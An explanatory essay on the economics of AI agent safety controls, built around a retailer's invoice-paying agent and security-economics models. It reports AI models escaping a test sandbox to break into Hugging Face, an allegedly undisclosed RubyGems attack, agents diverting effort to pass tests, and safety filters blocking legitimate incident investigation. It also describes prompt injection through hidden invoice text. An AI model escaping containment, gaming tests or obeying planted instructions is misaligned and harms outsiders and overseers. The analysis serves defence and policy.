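# Why markets underprovide some AI agent safety controls and who fills the gap

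## What agent safety controls are and who supplies them

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and acts through tools, for example by sending email, running code, changing records or making payments. A chatbot's mistake does little damage until a person acts on it, but an agent can make a mistaken bank transfer itself. An agent safety control is any mechanism that limits, checks, records, stops or reverses what an agent does, such as a spending cap or a backup of the database the agent writes to.

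Companies sell some of these controls ready to use, but others exist only as parts that each organisation has to assemble and maintain. Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar unevenness in ordinary computer security since about 2000, and much of their explanation concerns who bears the losses when security fails and who could have prevented the failure.

### A retailer whose agent pays the invoices

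A retailer with a few hundred suppliers might use an AI agent to read emailed invoices, match them to purchase orders, update supplier records and instruct the bank to pay. Someone could send an invoice with a notice in white text on a white background that the supplier has changed banks, along with instructions to update the account number and pay everything outstanding that day. Hiding instructions in material an agent reads is called prompt injection, and the agent may follow them as if its user had given them.

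The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, describes a similar attack. Hidden text in a stranger's email directs an agent to gather sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack needs an agent that reads untrusted content, can reach private data and can communicate with the outside. Removing any one of these abilities blocks the attack, but an invoice agent is of little use if it cannot read supplier email or cannot send anything out. The retailer also needs protection when nobody is attacking, because an agent can pay the same invoice twice by mistake.

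### The chain of actors

Several companies help build and run the agent that makes the payment. The model provider trains the model and sells access to it, so it is best placed to train the model to treat the text of an email as information rather than instructions. A toolkit maker publishes software that developers use to build an agent around the model. A platform sells an environment for building or running agents, often with its own agents and controls. The deployer, here the retailer, puts the agent to work, and the user, here the accounts clerk, gives it tasks and permissions. One firm can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models, publishes a toolkit and offers its own coding agent.

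The bank and the suppliers are outside this chain, but they can still help prevent harm. The Frontier Model Forum says third parties share responsibility, because a merchant or website that deals with an agent may be able to detect how much authority the agent has. A bank could also hold any payment to an account number that changed the day before.

A control can reach the retailer in three forms. A finished product needs only configuration. A framework-level control is a component or setting in a developer toolkit and works only if the deployer builds it in. A do-it-yourself control is one the deployer must design, assemble and maintain because no finished product supplies it. A finished product can be free. OWASP, the security non-profit that later published an Agent Control Standard, maps open-source tools alongside commercial ones in its *AI Security Solutions Landscape for Agentic AI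 Q2 2026* (2026).

Most controls exist in more than one form, so the last column below is a judgement about which form a deployer would mainly encounter in 2026.

| Control | What it does at the retailer | Who can install it | Main form of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | Let the agent pay approved suppliers up to a set sum, and nobody else | Platform, deployer, user; the bank through account limits | Finished product |
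| Input and output filters | Scan incoming email for planted instructions and outgoing messages for leaks | Model provider, platform, deployer | Finished product |
| Agent identity | Gives the agent its own login, separate from the clerk's | Platform, deployer | Finished product, on unsettled standards |
| Sandboxing | Opens attachments in a closed environment, away from other systems | Platform, toolkit maker, deployer | Toolkit component; finished in some coding agents |
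| Human approval | Holds a payment until the clerk confirms it | Toolkit maker supplies the pause, deployer sets the rule, user answers | Toolkit component; finished in many ready-made agents |
| Action logs | Record what the agent read, changed and paid | Platform, toolkit maker, deployer | Doubtful: toolkit component, with monitoring products on top |
| Stopping and revocation | Halt the agent and cancel its credentials | Platform, deployer, user | Doubtful: a product with do-it-yourself parts |
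| Undoing actions | Restores a changed record or gets a payment back | Deployer, often only with outside help | Do-it-yourself; finished for some data |
| Checks on agents that deal with other agents | Establish whom a supplier's agent acts for and what it may agree to | Deployer inside its own walls; beyond them, a shared operator or nobody | Do-it-yourself, with little demand so far |

### Limits, filters and identities

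Permission limits are the clearest example of a control available as a finished product. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, made one generally available in March 2026. Its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts every request from the agent to its tools and checks it against the customer's rules before letting it through. Staff can write the rules in ordinary language, which the software converts into Cedar, a formal policy language. Because the rules sit outside the agent's code, the gateway still checks the agent's requests when a hidden instruction fools the model. But the retailer has to choose its rules well, because "Pay only accounts on the approved list" gives no protection if the agent is allowed to edit the list.

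Many agent systems let users limit what the agent does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) covers 21 agent systems in production use as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as which folders or services the agent may reach, and 14 let them write policies. These counts somewhat overstate the protection users have, because many of the policies are plain-language notes that the model itself reads and is supposed to obey. Wang and colleagues compare this to asking the agent to promise to behave. A successful prompt injection compromises the same model that is supposed to enforce these policies.

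Filters examine text on its way into or out of the model and flag what looks like an attack or a leak. They work by probability, so some attacks get past them. Vendors have concentrated on filters. Zeltser and Sounil Yu maintain a catalog that sorts 239 AI security products into a grid of eight kinds of asset and six security functions, which come from a framework by the US standards institute NIST. Almost half the products fall in the same one of the 48 cells, which covers protecting the data that flows through a running AI system, while more than a quarter of the cells are empty. Platforms supply filters too. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), customers of its agent platform can now check the inputs of every call through the gateway to tools, models and other agents.

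Giving the agent its own identity lets the retailer tell the agent's actions from the clerk's and give the agent narrower rights. Okta, which sells login systems to companies, includes basic sign-on for agents in its core product at no extra cost and offers fuller governance in a separate product. Zeltser counts identity as the second major cluster in the market, with established firms such as SailPoint and dozens of startups. The product is finished, but it relies on standards that are still incomplete. The Frontier Model Forum points out that existing login protocols assume predictable software and one authenticated party. An agent that acts for a clerk and hands part of the job to another agent fits neither assumption.

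### Sandboxes, approvals and logs

Sandboxing means running the agent, or the risky part of its work, in a closed environment. If the invoice attachment carries malicious code, that code is cut off from other systems. OpenAI added sandboxing to its developer toolkit in April 2026, and OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) presents it as standard infrastructure that developers can build on. A coding agent may come with a sandbox, but a retailer that builds an invoice agent has to decide what goes inside one.

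A sandbox can fail when it is configured to give an agent too much access. Wang and colleagues cite a July 2025 incident in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database, and they trace it to a configuration that gave the agent write access to live systems during development work. A sandbox offers even less protection against a fraudulent payment, because the retailer has deliberately allowed payments through it.

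*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026) examines the source code and technical documents of 70 publicly available agent projects. About 17% ran the agent with no isolation, 45% put it in a separate process, 31% used containers (a stronger form of separation) and 7% used a finer-grained sandbox. The sample is broad but not random, and it mixes small hobby tools with enterprise systems, so the figures are a better guide to what isolation the available tools provide than to what large companies use.

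Human approval is harder to set up than it looks. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a toolkit in which a developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the agent tries to use that tool, the run pauses and returns a saved state, then resumes once the developer's application has approved or rejected the action. The retailer still has to decide which payments trigger the pause, which clerk sees the request, what the screen shows and what happens when the clerk is on holiday. The documentation also warns that input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and that applications built with the toolkit do not automatically inherit the more finished reviewer OpenAI provides for Codex, its own coding agent.

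Ready-made agents do better here. Wang and colleagues examined 21 systems and found that 15 ask for approval while they run. But people may not read the requests, especially when there are many. A single coding task can produce dozens of prompts, and Wang and colleagues note that web users clicked through more than 90% of browser security warnings.

Logs are harder to classify. Of the projects in Wei's sample, 40% had no log of security events, 35% had simple text logs, 20% had structured records of who did what and when, and 5% had logs designed to reveal tampering. Yet the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Security Innovator Market Map* (2026) lists monitoring, under the name "observability", as a product category alongside identity, governance, supply-chain integrity and guardrails. The retailer can buy a monitoring dashboard, but it can show that a particular email led to a particular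 change of account number only if the agent's builders chose to record the necessary information.

### Stopping and undoing

The market offers far fewer products for use after something has gone wrong than before. In the catalog, nine products cover any kind of response to an incident involving AI, and two cover recovery. Zeltser and Yu searched specifically for such products and mostly found announcements, promises about the future and general recovery tools relabeled as AI products. Zeltser explains that the catalog admits only products that are generally available or in public preview, and that the maintainers check vendors' claims against public sources. They could still miss a capability that a vendor does not document. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), a small research firm's review of 46 vendors and offers, likewise treats missing public evidence as an uncertainty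 to resolve, not as proof that a capability is missing.

Stopping an agent is the most doubtful of the nine cases. Okta promises on its product page that customers can "instantly revoke rogue agents with an off switch", but its support page describes a manual procedure. An administrator disables the agent's record, then the linked application, then the server that issues its access tokens. Tokens already issued keep working until they expire, unless the administrator revokes them too. Customers who want a fast reaction must set up their own alerts and keep a written response plan. As of mid-2026, Okta planned automatic triggers but had not released them. If the retailer's agent starts emptying the account at night, the product helps only if the retailer has set up an alert and someone is available to respond.

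Undoing an action is harder still, for reasons that have little to do with software quality. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever is undoing the action must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A retailer can meet all three when correcting a doctored supplier record if it catches the change before the next payment run. Once a payment has gone through, the conditions are no longer met, because the money is in someone else's account and the retailer has no authority to take it out.

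*Can You Undo It?* comes with a tool that sorts agent actions by how recoverable they are. Of 203 actions outside its safest class, 115 fell into the least recoverable one. That proportion is rough because the ratings are drafts, and only 75 of 148 matched when one of the two authors reviewed a sample with AI assistance. The tool leaves backups and restoration to the deployer.

When the earlier state cannot be restored exactly, a system can compensate with a second action that offsets the first, such as sending a correction after a mistaken notice. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary computer screens, classifies completed financial settlements as irreversible, beyond even compensation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) allows for rollback if the system saves checkpoints and a compensating action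 exists for each effect already produced. For a payment, the compensating action is a refund, which a thief will not give.

Undo exists as a product within these limits. Rubrik (2026), a backup company, sells a feature that links an agent's mistake to an earlier healthy snapshot and restores the data. Its examples, a dropped database and deleted sales records, both involve data the customer held all along. But restoring an entire old snapshot also erases any legitimate work colleagues have done since, as Waghmare and Sufi demonstrated with files.

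### Agents that deal with other agents

If a supplier also deploys an agent, and the two agents settle payment terms between themselves, the retailer would want to know whom the other agent represents, what it may agree to and who answers for its mistakes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, sorts such situations by who governs them. When every agent belongs to the retailer, the retailer can impose whatever checks it likes. On a marketplace that several companies share, it relies on rules agreed with the other companies. The open internet has no central authority, and some of the necessary controls are beyond the reach of any single deployer.

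It is too early to call this a gap in the market. Reid and colleagues found in interviews with industry that companies in mid-2026 rarely designed their agents to coordinate with one another, so vendors may offer little because there is almost no demand.

### Incentives and the supply of security

The age of a control explains little of this pattern. Prompt injection is a recent problem, yet buyers can choose from more than a hundred products that guard the data flowing through a running AI system. Audit logs and backups are decades old, but two-fifths of the projects in Wei's sample kept no audit trail, and recovery products for AI barely exist. Zeltser offers a better explanation, drawn from Yu's earlier work on security products in general: identifying and protecting depend mostly on technology, while responding and recovering depend on people, whose work can't be packaged as a product.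 This explains much of the shortage of recovery products, but not the missing audit logs, since logging is entirely a matter of technology.

Security economics studies the incentives behind security failures. *Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, is usually considered the field's founding text. It argued that "information insecurity is at least as much due to perverse incentives", while the common view at the time was that better access controls, cryptography and firewalls would solve the problem.

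Anderson began with disputes over cash machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof lay on the customer, who could almost never meet it. Banks in those countries grew careless and fraud became widespread, while American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security. Anderson concluded that trouble is likely wherever the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails.

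Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, recalls that he had puzzled over the banks for years until the economist Hal Varian suggested over dinner in May 2000 that badly placed liability had made the British ones lazy. The paper that followed drew about 17 listeners at its conference. Six months later he and Varian organised the first Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, which turned scattered observations into a discipline.

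Much of the argument relies on three concepts from economics. The first is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the decision that caused it. Anderson relates Varian's example of home computers that criminals take over to flood websites with traffic. An owner might gladly spend $100 on software to protect their own computer, but would hardly spend $1 to stop it from attacking Amazon. A retailer is in a similar position to that owner if an attacker uses the retailer's agent to send convincing false invoices to its business partners.

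A control is underprovided when spending one more dollar on it would save society more than one dollar of expected harm. Suppose the next dollar the retailer spends would prevent 60 cents of its own expected losses and 90 cents of its suppliers'. That dollar would prevent $1.50 of harm in total, but if the retailer counts only its own losses, it won't spend a dollar to save 60 cents. If a control would cost more than the harm it prevents, its absence is not underprovision.

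A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from those who do not pay. A published collection of known prompt injections is a fair example. Every retailer that tests its agent against the collection benefits without using it up, and the company that compiled it has trouble charging anyone. The vendor of a paid filtering service can charge more easily because it can cut off customers who stop paying.

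The retailer can choose among dozens of vendors to inspect the fraudulent email, but it has to work out for itself how to stop the agent at night and whom to call about the money. Why do companies sell some of these controls and leave the others to their customers?

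## When the harm falls on outsiders

Markets underprovide some controls partly because those controls mostly protect people other than the buyer, who has little reason to pay for them. Economists have a simple way to estimate the resulting shortfall in protection, starting with how much a firm would spend if it considered only its own interests.

### How much a firm spends for its own sake

The usual starting point is the Gordon–Loeb model, which the accounting scholars Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, describes a company with a store of data to protect. Before it spends anything, the company faces a probability v of a breach, and a breach would cost it L, so its expected loss is vL. Spending z on security lowers the probability from v to S(z, v). The company picks the z that makes this sum as small as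 possible:

S(z, v) · L + z

The first term is the expected loss that remains, and the second is what the company spends on security. The company should keep spending until the next dollar would reduce expected loss by only a dollar.

To get a number out of this, we need a formula for S. A simple one is

S = v / (αz + 1)

where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. If α is 0.00001 per dollar, the first $100,000 halves the probability of a breach, and halving it again takes another $200,000. Setting the saving from the last dollar equal to one dollar gives the best amount to spend:

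z\* = (√(vαL) − 1) / α

Suppose, using invented figures, that the retailer faces a 40% chance over a year that someone deceives its invoice agent, and would lose $1 million if that happened. Then vαL is 4, its square root is 2, and z\* is $100,000. Spending that much cuts the chance of a breach to 20%. The retailer's expected cost, including security, is then $300,000, compared with $400,000 if it spent nothing on security.

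Now suppose the same breach would also cost other people $3 million, through false invoices sent in the retailer's name. The total loss is then $4 million, vαL is 16, and the right amount to spend is $300,000.

| | Retailer spends $100,000 | Retailer spends $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach | 20% | 10% |
| Retailer's expected loss | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Other people's expected loss | $600,000 | $300,000 |
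| Security spending | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Total expected cost | $900,000 | $700,000 |

The extra $200,000 of security would save society $400,000 in expected losses, but the retailer has no reason to spend the money because its own total would rise from $300,000 to $400,000, the same as with no security at all. The other parties would gain $300,000, so in principle they could pay the retailer $150,000 for the extra protection and everyone would be better off. But a few hundred suppliers would have to agree to this in advance, along with strangers who don't know they will be victims.

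The shortfall gets worse when nearly all the harm falls on outsiders. With these values of v and α, a firm whose own loss is below $250,000 spends nothing, because even the first dollar saves it less than a dollar. If only $200,000 of the $4 million loss fell on the retailer, the right amount to spend would still be $300,000, but the retailer would spend nothing and the total expected cost would be $1.6 million. So under the model, no deployer would buy a control that benefits almost only outsiders, and vendors have little reason to build one. The outsiders may still buy their own defenses, but then hundreds of suppliers each pay for a filter against false invoices that one control at the retailer could have stopped.

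Gordon and Loeb also found that, for two broad classes of formula for S, the best spending z never exceeds vL/e, or about 37% of the expected loss. For the formula used here the limit is lower, at 25%, which the retailer exactly reaches. The result assumes that each additional dollar buys less protection than the one before, and that spending can bring the probability close to zero but never all the way. The guide reports that the mathematicians Marc Lelarge and Yuliy Baryshnikov extended the rule to many other formulas, while papers by Willemson and Hausken showed that it can fail when the assumptions do. Agent controls may well break the first assumption, because a half-built sandbox protects almost nobody and the money spent finishing it can buy far more protection than the money spent starting it.

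In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and colleagues extended the model by replacing the firm's private loss with the total loss to society, which includes losses to other organizations and individuals. The ceiling is the same share of this larger total. For the retailer, the private ceiling is about $147,000 and the social one about $589,000. The right amount, $300,000, is therefore more than twice what any purely self-interested firm in its position would spend under the model's conditions. But even when harm to outsiders is counted, the social ceiling limits how much spending is justified.

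The model deals with prevention and treats the size of the loss as fixed. Some agent controls reduce the loss instead. An off switch, for example, can limit how many bad payments follow the first, though it doesn't make the first less likely. This difference matters little for the argument because the firm cares about the probability multiplied by the loss, so halving the loss is worth as much to it as halving the probability.

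### The break-in at Hugging Face

Real figures for outsiders' losses are hard to find, but in one 2026 incident it is fairly clear who did what. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a detection system that uses language models to separate real threats from routine noise. When the company published the disclosure on July 16, it didn't know whose agents had attacked it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal alert on July 19 started an investigation that linked OpenAI's models to the break-in on July 20. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face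 had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, and had begun containing the damage before the two companies' teams made contact.

Hugging Face, the victim, also had to repair the damage from a failure of OpenAI's safety controls. Its staff closed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. They also had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze. When they tried to use commercial AI models for this, the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because the filters could not tell someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The team switched to running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on the company's own hardware.

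The disclosure does not include a cost for this work. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for the agents' full records and for $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face's community build defenses. As of late July, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request, according to TechSpot. OpenAI did give Hugging Face access to its program for vetted security teams and helped with the investigation.

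OpenAI's own costs are somewhat clearer. Its investigation used 3 million hours of processor time, which experts valued at $4 million to $15 million in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026). Some or all of that may have come out of the existing research budget. In August OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks and adopted safeguards that would add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). These costs can't all be attributed to the break-in, because OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and it had separately concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a critical cybersecurity risk.

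Most of the changes are controls that keep agents away from other people's systems. OpenAI built more isolated sandboxes and added network barriers meant to hold even if an agent compromises one component. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or testing. Staff on duty are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

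OpenAI already had much of this before July. It monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but it did not run those monitors on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, since the company improved its monitors with hindsight. In a later test, OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

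OpenAI had protected the products its customers used better than the tests whose failure harmed an outsider. This is what we would expect from the externality argument, although there are other explanations. OpenAI had deliberately turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. That explains the missing filters, but not the missing monitors, which could have watched the tests without changing the scores.

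A second explanation is inattention. The agents also took over one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An internal team had noticed disallowed internet access as early as late May, but its significance didn't reach the people who later handled the security response. OpenAI had reason to protect its own cluster, so weak incentives alone don't explain why it missed the attack. I would not generalize too far from OpenAI to the retailer, because OpenAI both developed and operated the model, and the harm came from a test rather than a product in use.

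### Cheap work and expensive checking

Monitoring adds to the cost of every task an agent performs. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy around that cost in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of work.) They assume that the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result barely falls because it depends on human time and experience. Over time, agents can therefore do more and more work that nobody can afford to check.

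According to Catalini and colleagues, this explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first, because a person can judge the output in seconds. When a task is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, a firm can profit by deploying an agent without checking its work, while the rest of the economy carries much of the risk. Catalini and colleagues call this a "Trojan Horse" externality because the output scores well on what people measure but fails on what they wanted.

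The retailer could face this choice with every invoice. If a proper check costs $2 and would save the retailer $1.50 and its suppliers another $1.50, the retailer skips it. If the agent becomes cheaper to run, the retailer will process more invoices without the check, and the suppliers' losses will grow.

Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of human checkers to shrink as well. Agents take over the routine work through which junior staff learn to spot errors, and senior staff turn their expertise into training data for their replacements.

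Much depends on whether humans have to do the checking. Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, since similar systems share blind spots. Hugging Face's experience is some evidence against this. Its AI tools flagged the break-in and, by the company's account, did days of analysis in hours. The model it used also came from a different developer than the ones that attacked it, which should reduce the overlap in blind spots. But investigating a known attack is easier than certifying that thousands of ordinary-looking payments are correct. And even if checks were very cheap, part of the externality would remain, because a firm would buy only as many as saved it money.

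### Whether prices can restrain an agent

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter asks whether market forces might provide some restraint even if no one buys a safety control. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, but the paper presents the author's views, not the bank's.

In the model, each firm hands an amount of AI capacity, A, to an agent. The agent puts a part of it, a, into useful work and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorized task, such as passing a performance test without delivering the software the firm wanted. The owner knows that the agent has mixed aims but can't enforce how it uses the capacity. The agent chooses b to maximize

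m · Π(a) + f(b)

where Π(a) is the firm's profit from useful work and f(b) is the agent's score on the unauthorized task. The factor m brings in the danger to everyone. Pinter assumes that diversion across the economy raises the probability q of a common loss, after which people keep only a fraction ρ of their income. That makes m equal to 1 − q + ρq. With a 10% chance of losing half of all income, for example, m is 0.95, and the agent values a dollar of profit at 95 cents.

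Price changes then help reduce diversion. If agents everywhere divert capacity, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labor, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labor makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable at the margin. An agent that cares about profit at all now gives up more profit by diverting, so it diverts less than it otherwise would.

The common loss can weaken this restraint. It reduces profits but not the agent's score on the unauthorized task, since an agent can pass a test even if a disaster later wipes out the firm's income. As diversion raises the risk, useful work becomes less attractive, which encourages more diversion. The model can therefore settle at either of two outcomes, one with little diversion and high profits and the other with a lot of diversion and low profits. When Pinter holds the risk fixed, the model has only one outcome.

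No single firm is large enough to change the common risk, so each one treats it as given when deciding how much AI to install. In the version with a single industry, firms can buy too much AI capacity, and a small coordinated cut would leave people better off. This doesn't hold in general, as Pinter also gives a two-industry example in which firms buy too little in one industry.

In Pinter's model, owners can pay for verification, which reduces the agent's incentive to divert. Pinter finds that spending more on verification doesn't necessarily make people better off if AI capacity stays the same. When all firms verify more, agents do more useful work, which raises demand for labor and therefore wages. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which undoes some of the improvement. A small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification can do better, because it lowers diversion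 and the common risk without sacrificing useful production. A vendor of controls can't arrange such a shift because it sells to one firm at a time, usually on top of AI the firm has already bought.

The price mechanism applies only when an agent weighs profit against some other goal and there is enough diversion across the economy to move wages. An invoice agent that obeys a hidden instruction or pays a bill twice by mistake isn't making that trade-off. The paper's numbers are also tentative. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central answers implied little diversion and little additional harm from the common risk, but their adverse scenarios implied much larger losses.

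### Reputation and contracts

Harm to outsiders can also cost the firm money, so the examples so far, which assume it costs the firm nothing, are too pessimistic. *Investing in Cybersecurity* counts revenue lost through a damaged reputation and the cost of successful lawsuits as part of the firm's own loss L. A supplier that receives false invoices from the retailer's account may stop doing business with the retailer, or may be entitled to compensation under a contract.

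Even partial pressure of this kind can achieve most of the possible improvement. Suppose it shifts $1.25 million of the outsiders' $3 million back to the retailer, whose own stake rises to $2.25 million. The retailer then spends $200,000 on security, and the total expected cost falls from $900,000 to about $733,000. Shifting about two-fifths of the outside harm to the retailer achieves more than four-fifths of the possible improvement because the first additional dollars spent on security prevent the most harm.

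OpenAI faced some of this pressure after the break-in. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini wrote that its handling of the incident would probably affect the initial price. A well-known company dealing with investors and a named victim has good reason to spend money repairing its reputation.

But reputation works only if someone traces the harm to its source. In May 2026, an attack forced the maintainers of RubyGems, a public library of software packages, to suspend new account registrations (Kovacs, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*, 2026). Outside researchers connected the attack to OpenAI's agents only in September, and they also reported that OpenAI had not told RubyGems (Willison, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, 2026). If this is right, the maintainers had no one to hold responsible for four months,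 and OpenAI, as Willison points out, either could not find the attack in its own records or found it and kept quiet.

Contracts cover suppliers and customers, but not strangers like these, whose remaining option is the law. In September, a non-profit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, seeking a court order but no damages, and OpenAI calls the case meritless (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

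### When defenses send attackers next door

A firm can also spend too much on security. Imagine a gang that has time to defraud only one of two similar retailers and picks whichever looks easier. The victim would lose $1 million. If both look equally easy, the gang tosses a coin, so each retailer has an expected loss of $500,000.

One retailer could spend $50,000 on a visible defense that makes it look like the harder target. Its expected loss drops to zero, and its neighbor's doubles to $1 million. If the neighbor then buys the same defense, the gang goes back to choosing between them by coin toss. Together the retailers have spent $100,000 and prevented no losses, and each is tempted to spend a little more than the other. Because the side effect on outsiders is harmful here, private spending is too high, whereas in the earlier case it was too low.

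The example assumes that the defense only redirects the gang. If the defense also made the fraud less likely to succeed elsewhere, or helped the police catch the gang, the neighbor would benefit too. The example also assumes that the attacker compares targets. Someone who plants hidden instructions on a public web page for any agent that visits doesn't choose a victim, so one retailer's filter doesn't divert that attack to another retailer. Invoice fraud tailored to a particular company is closer to the example.

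The same firm can therefore overspend on some protections and underspend on others. A retailer may buy too much protection against tailored fraud and too little against its own agent harming others. Measuring its total security budget would not reveal either problem.

### Which controls mainly protect outsiders

The table below shows roughly how the benefits divide for the invoice agent. Its entries are judgments about typical cases, and some could differ for another agent.

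| Control | What the retailer avoids | What outsiders avoid | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming email | Fraudulent payments from its account | Attacks that use the agent as a stepping stone | Retailer |
| Payment limits | Large mistaken payments | Little | Retailer |
| Backup and restoration | Loss of its own records | Little | Retailer |
| Filter on outgoing messages | Leaks of its own secrets | False invoices and leaks of their data | Shared |
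| Off switch | Further payments and damage | Attacks that continue until morning | Shared |
| Limits on network access | Some theft of data | Break-ins to their systems | Outsiders |
| Identity that others can check | Some disputes over orders | Dealings with an agent that lacks authority | Outsiders |
| Records that trace harm to its source | Time spent finding its own errors | Losses they cannot pin on anyone | Outsiders |

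Good records can make the retailer worse off. If they let a supplier prove that the retailer's agent sent a false invoice, the retailer may have to pay for the damage. A purely self-interested firm therefore has some reason to keep records that help it fix errors but would not help a victim make a claim. This may contribute to the patchy logging in Wei's sample of agent projects, though developers of small open-source tools could just as easily have left logs out to save time.

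The finished products on sale match this division only in part. Filters and payment limits mostly protect the buyer and are easy to find, while agent identities that outsiders can check still depend on unfinished standards. Backup and restoration fit the division worst, because a retailer that loses its supplier records bears nearly all of the loss itself, yet vendors sell very little to help it recover.

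## How responsibility is divided along the supply chain

Markets can also underprovide a control when several companies could each help to supply it and each is better off if another does the work. This can happen even when the whole loss falls on companies that are party to the sale. It could explain why a retailer struggles to buy controls such as a way to restore records its agent has damaged. Harm to outsiders doesn't explain that difficulty, because these controls mainly protect the retailer.

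### Three kinds of joint defense

*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) compares three ways separate efforts can combine into one defense, using the example of a city wall. In the total-effort case, the wall's strength depends on the sum of the builders' work. Resistance to prompt injection is roughly like this, because several parties each stop some attacks. The model provider trains the model to ignore instructions in emails, the toolkit maker labels email text as untrusted, and the deployer scans incoming mail.

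In the weakest-link case, a control is only as good as its weakest part. An audit trail works this way. To show that a particular email led to a changed account number, a retailer needs records of what the model received, which tool the agent called and what changed in the database. If any of these is missing, the retailer cannot show the connection. Restoring damaged records is similar, because every system the agent changed must have saved its earlier state.

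In the best-shot case, only the strongest control matters. If three companies each cap the agent's payments, the agent can pay no more than the strictest cap allows.

Each company in Varian's model chooses its own effort x to maximize

P · v − c · x

where P is the probability that the system works, v is what the company gains if it does, and c is what a unit of effort costs the company. P depends on everyone's effort, but each company counts only its own v and c.

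The invented figures below apply this to the invoice agent. As in the earlier example, fraud has a 40% chance of succeeding if nobody does anything, and x units of protection reduce that chance to 40% / (1 + x). The provider can protect the agent most cheaply because it already has the staff and equipment to train models, but it loses much less than the retailer when fraud succeeds.

| | Loss if the fraud succeeds | Cost of one unit of protection | Loss divided by cost |
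|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer (the retailer) | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | 10 |
| Model provider | $150,000 | $20,000 | 7.5 |
| Toolkit maker | $100,000 | $50,000 | 2 |

When security depends on the companies' total effort, the company with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free ride. The retailer buys one unit, which halves the chance of fraud. After that, the provider would save only 75 cents for another dollar it spent, and the toolkit maker only 20 cents, so neither does anything. The work falls to the wrong company, since the provider could supply four units for $80,000, less than the retailer pays for one.

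In the weakest-link case, the company with the lowest ratio of savings to spending sets the level of safety for the whole chain. In this example, that company is the toolkit maker. Its first dollar of safety work would save it only 80 cents, so it does nothing, and anything the other two companies spent would be wasted.

In the best-shot case, one company again does all the work. Varian says it is the one with the highest ratio, but these figures also allow a second stable outcome, in which the provider does the work and the retailer free rides. Suppose the provider has already done about 0.7 units, the amount it would choose alone. A full unit would cost the retailer $100,000 but save it only about $31,000, because the retailer's work would replace the provider's instead of adding to it.

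| | Who works when each company decides alone | Resulting chance of fraud | What would be cheapest for the three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Deployer | 20% | Provider does four units; chance falls to 8% |
| Weakest link | Nobody | 40% | Each does about 0.7 units; chance falls to 23% |
| Best shot | Deployer, or possibly the provider | 20% or 23% | Provider does four units; chance falls to 8% |

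The order of decisions also matters. A provider trains its model before the retailer builds anything with it, so in the total-effort and best-shot cases the provider can do nothing, knowing that the retailer will then find it worthwhile to protect itself. Varian finds that in these cases the system is sometimes less reliable, and never more reliable, when companies decide in sequence than when they decide at the same time.

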